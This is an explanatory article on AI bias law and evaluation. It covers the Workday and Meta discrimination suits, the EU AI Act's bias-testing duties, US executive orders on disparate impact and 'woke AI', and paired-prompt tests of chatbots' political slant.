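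California's new privacy rules on automated decisions start on the same day but define automation more narrowly. They cover software only if it substantially replaces human judgement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). If a recruiter understands a score, weighs it against other information and has the power to ignore it, the system falls outside California's rules but could easily fall within Colorado's. Where California's rules do apply, they go further, because the business must generally offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a human.

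### Is the software company responsible?

The most important American test of older discrimination law is *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells recruitment software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023 after applying for more than 100 jobs through its platform and getting none. Some rejections came within hours, according to the Columbus radio station BIN 1230's summary of Reuters reporting, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Mobley and three later plaintiffs allege that the software disadvantages Black people, women, older people and people with disabilities.

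Workday replied that it only supplies software and its customers do the hiring. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency, as Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024) summarises. She also dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination, because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them. But she let the disparate impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday could be its customers' agent. Under that theory, a company that rejects applicants on an employer's behalf may be answerable under the same law as the employer. Epstein Becker Green quotes Lin as writing that treating software differently from human decision-makers "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era".

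In May 2025 she provisionally allowed people over 40 to join the age claim, since they all raised the question of whether the system disadvantages older applicants. Workday later argued that the federal age law gives job applicants no right to sue over disparate impact, a position two federal appeals courts have accepted, HR Dive reported. The age claim was still in the case in November 2026.

The ruling of 22 June 2026 extended the theory of vendor liability. Lin allowed claims under California law even for applicants who live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, 2026). Under that law, an agent is directly liable for its own conduct, so the plaintiffs do not first have to show that each employer is liable. Lin also kept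 a claim by Jill Hughes, a cancer survivor with asthma (CXM, 2026), that the software can infer illness from proxies such as medical leave. Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday told Reuters that the claims are false and that its technology looks only at qualifications (*Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, Claims Journal, 2026).

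These rulings address only whether the allegations, if true, would break the law, not whether the software discriminates. In September the plaintiffs asked to represent whole classes of applicants. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features ever scored most of these people, since employers choose whether to switch those features on. Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on what caused the rejections and did not analyse age, because the data Workday and others handed over don't include it.

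That gap is serious because nobody can calculate a four-fifths ratio for older applicants without knowing who is older and whom the software scored. Workday also argues, less convincingly, that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. But people join such a lawsuit because employers rejected them. Suppose employers with the feature reject 97% of older applicants and the others reject 93%. The feature could be cutting older applicants' chances by more than half, yet almost everyone in the lawsuit would still describe both kinds of employer the same way. A useful comparison would need to include successful applicants and younger ones.

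Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

### "Not in the rooms where it happened"

Unlike the plaintiffs suing Workday, people who challenge an AI-assisted decision may not know which product was used. In July 2026, 26 Meta employees claimed that the company had used AI to choose people for layoffs and had singled out those on medical, parental or family leave. Fortune (2026) reported that they were among about 8,000 people, a tenth of the workforce, whom Meta had said it would lay off. The complaint lists activity monitoring, records of how much employees used AI, and algorithm-assisted performance rankings. The employees argue that someone on leave cannot accumulate many of these scores.

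A neutral-looking measure, such as total tasks completed, could put people who take leave at a disadvantage. Someone who completes ten tasks a week for 26 weeks has a total of 260. If she takes 12 weeks of leave, her total falls to 140, below the 156 of a colleague who completes six a week and takes no leave. Dividing her total by the 14 weeks she worked would put her back at ten a week.

But the employees would also have to prove that Meta used such a total and that it affected the layoffs. Meta denies this and maintains that managers made the selections using documented, neutral criteria, according to the law firm Holland & Hart. The number of plaintiffs is also weak evidence of a disparity. If 5% of Meta's roughly 80,000 employees had been on leave and the company had chosen people at random, it would have laid off about 400 people on leave. To show a disparity, the plaintiffs need the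 layoff rates for people on leave and for everyone else, and Meta has those records.

On 17 July Judge William Orrick refused to block the layoffs. He thought the case raised "serious questions" but observed that the plaintiffs "were not in the rooms where it happened" (BNN Bloomberg, *Meta lawsuit highlights issues on discriminatory AI tools*, 2026). They had also signed agreements to take disputes to private arbitration, so each will have to argue the merits alone and in confidence (Carlton Fields, 2026). Even if one of them obtained proof that the scores penalised workers for taking leave, the others might never see it. In August Orrick was still unconvinced that the plaintiffs were likely to win (Miller, *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*, 2026).

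California has regulations against automated systems that produce a disparate impact on women or people with disabilities, so legal challenges there are limited more by a lack of evidence than by the definition of bias. That lack of evidence may also explain why the expected wave of lawsuits over AI in employment hasn't arrived.

### Europe's duty to look

The European Union's AI Act requires more of developers, and at an earlier stage. Developers of high-risk systems, which include software for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, must examine their training and test data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination. They must then take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The Act emphasizes systems whose outputs affect their later inputs, such as the patrol software that learned from data produced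 by its own patrols.

The Act has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule, so a developer has to decide which differences matter and defend that choice to a regulator. The duty concerns data, so it would clearly cover hiring records in which managers had undervalued women. It fits cases like the A-level algorithm less well, because the problem there came from a rule in the model, though other parts of the Act require testing and risk management.

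Checking for bias by race or health requires data on people's race or health, which European data protection law normally forbids organisations to process. The AI Act makes an exception that lets developers use such data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Developers must restrict access to the data, document why they needed it, keep it from other organisations and delete it once the bias is corrected. Sex and age are not specially protected, so developers can test for bias by sex or age under the ordinary data protection rules.

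The high-risk rules, which contain most of the duty to look for bias, were due to apply to companies from 2 August 2026. Amendments adopted that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The amendments also made it easier to look for bias by extending the exception for sensitive data to organisations that use AI systems and to systems outside the high-risk category, though using the data must still be strictly necessary.

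### Washington's case against disparate impact

The US federal government has moved in the opposite direction. On 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights law, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* noted. The EEOC had earlier supported Mobley against Workday, citing its own AI hiring guidance, which it has since deleted.

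According to the order, disparate impact treats unequal results as discrimination even when nobody has discriminated, so employers who fear lawsuits will balance their hiring by race, which is itself discrimination. This concern has some basis. In 2004 the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black ones, and in 2009 the Supreme Court held that this had illegally discriminated against those who passed. In 1991 Congress had already banned employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race or sex. An employer that corrected its career-break model by adding points to every woman's score would probably break that law.

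Defenders of disparate impact reply that employers can still justify a requirement if the job needs it. The Supreme Court accepted the doctrine in 1971, in a case about a power company that demanded diplomas and test scores that had little to do with its jobs, and Congress wrote it into the employment statute in 1991. The doctrine matters especially for software, because a model has no motive for a plaintiff to uncover. Lin has already dismissed the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, so without disparate impact Mobley's case would be over. Employers can also respond to a disparity without favouring anyone by race or sex, for example by removing career breaks from the model if they don't predict good work.

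An executive order cannot repeal a statute. Gerald Maatman, a lawyer who defends employers, told CXM that the disparate impact theory is "alive and well" in private lawsuits. The Justice Department's June 2026 opinion against the EEOC's guidelines on it also left private claims in place. But applicants must now find and pay for their own evidence in cases the government might once have investigated, and the Meta case shows how little of that evidence they can see.

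### When the correction is the bias

In July 2025 a second order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, used "bias" in yet another sense. It requires large language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and to act as "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers must not deliberately build in ideological judgements, and the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as the main example. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to write these requirements into contracts and to ask suppliers for documents such as model cards.

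The order's best example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders. Google had withdrawn the feature from its Gemini chatbot in February 2024, explaining that it had tuned the software to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The debiasing failed because, while a mix of races is a sensible default for a picture of "a doctor", a picture of an eighteenth-century statesman has to match the historical record.

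Critics such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argue that the order will discourage companies from correcting biases against minorities and that the government should not decide which opinions a chatbot may express. The order includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" in its list of suspect ideas. Some claims about these ideas are contestable, but others are empirical findings, such as the finding that less is spent on medical care for Black patients than for equally ill white patients. A supplier worried about its contract might find it safer to have its model avoid the subject.

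A third order, in December 2025, made the same argument against Colorado's 2024 act, claiming that it might "force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects. That could happen if a lender with accurate records changed its predictions only to equalise approval rates. But the argument does not fit the hospital software, which became better at identifying sick patients when its makers reduced the disparity.

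### Testing chatbots for political slant

Developers usually test political even-handedness with paired requests, much as auditors swap names on a résumé. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic used 1,350 pairs, such as one request to explain why the Democratic approach to health care is better and another for the Republican approach. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main grader, judged whether the two answers were equally helpful and thorough. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed on 97% of pairs, Grok 4 on 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94%, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 on 66%. All five models now have successors. Small differences between companies mean little, because Anthropic designed the test and used its own model as the main grader.

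In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI tested its models with about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. It checked the answers for faults such as presenting an opinion as the model's own or covering only one side. The models stayed close to neutral on calmly worded questions but showed more of these faults on emotional ones, especially those with a strongly liberal slant.

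Another method is to ask the public. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) had about 10,000 Americans compare answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Both Republicans and Democrats tended to see the answers as leaning left, and instructing the models to be neutral reduced this impression. A perceived slant isn't necessarily an error, though, since readers may see an accurate answer as partisan.

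Paired tests have a similar limit. They assume that both requests deserve equally good answers, which is reasonable for a dispute about the proper size of government. But a model that wrote equally confident essays for and against the claim that human activity is warming the climate would do well on symmetry and badly on accuracy. The July 2025 order requires both truthfulness and neutrality but gives developers no rule for when they conflict.
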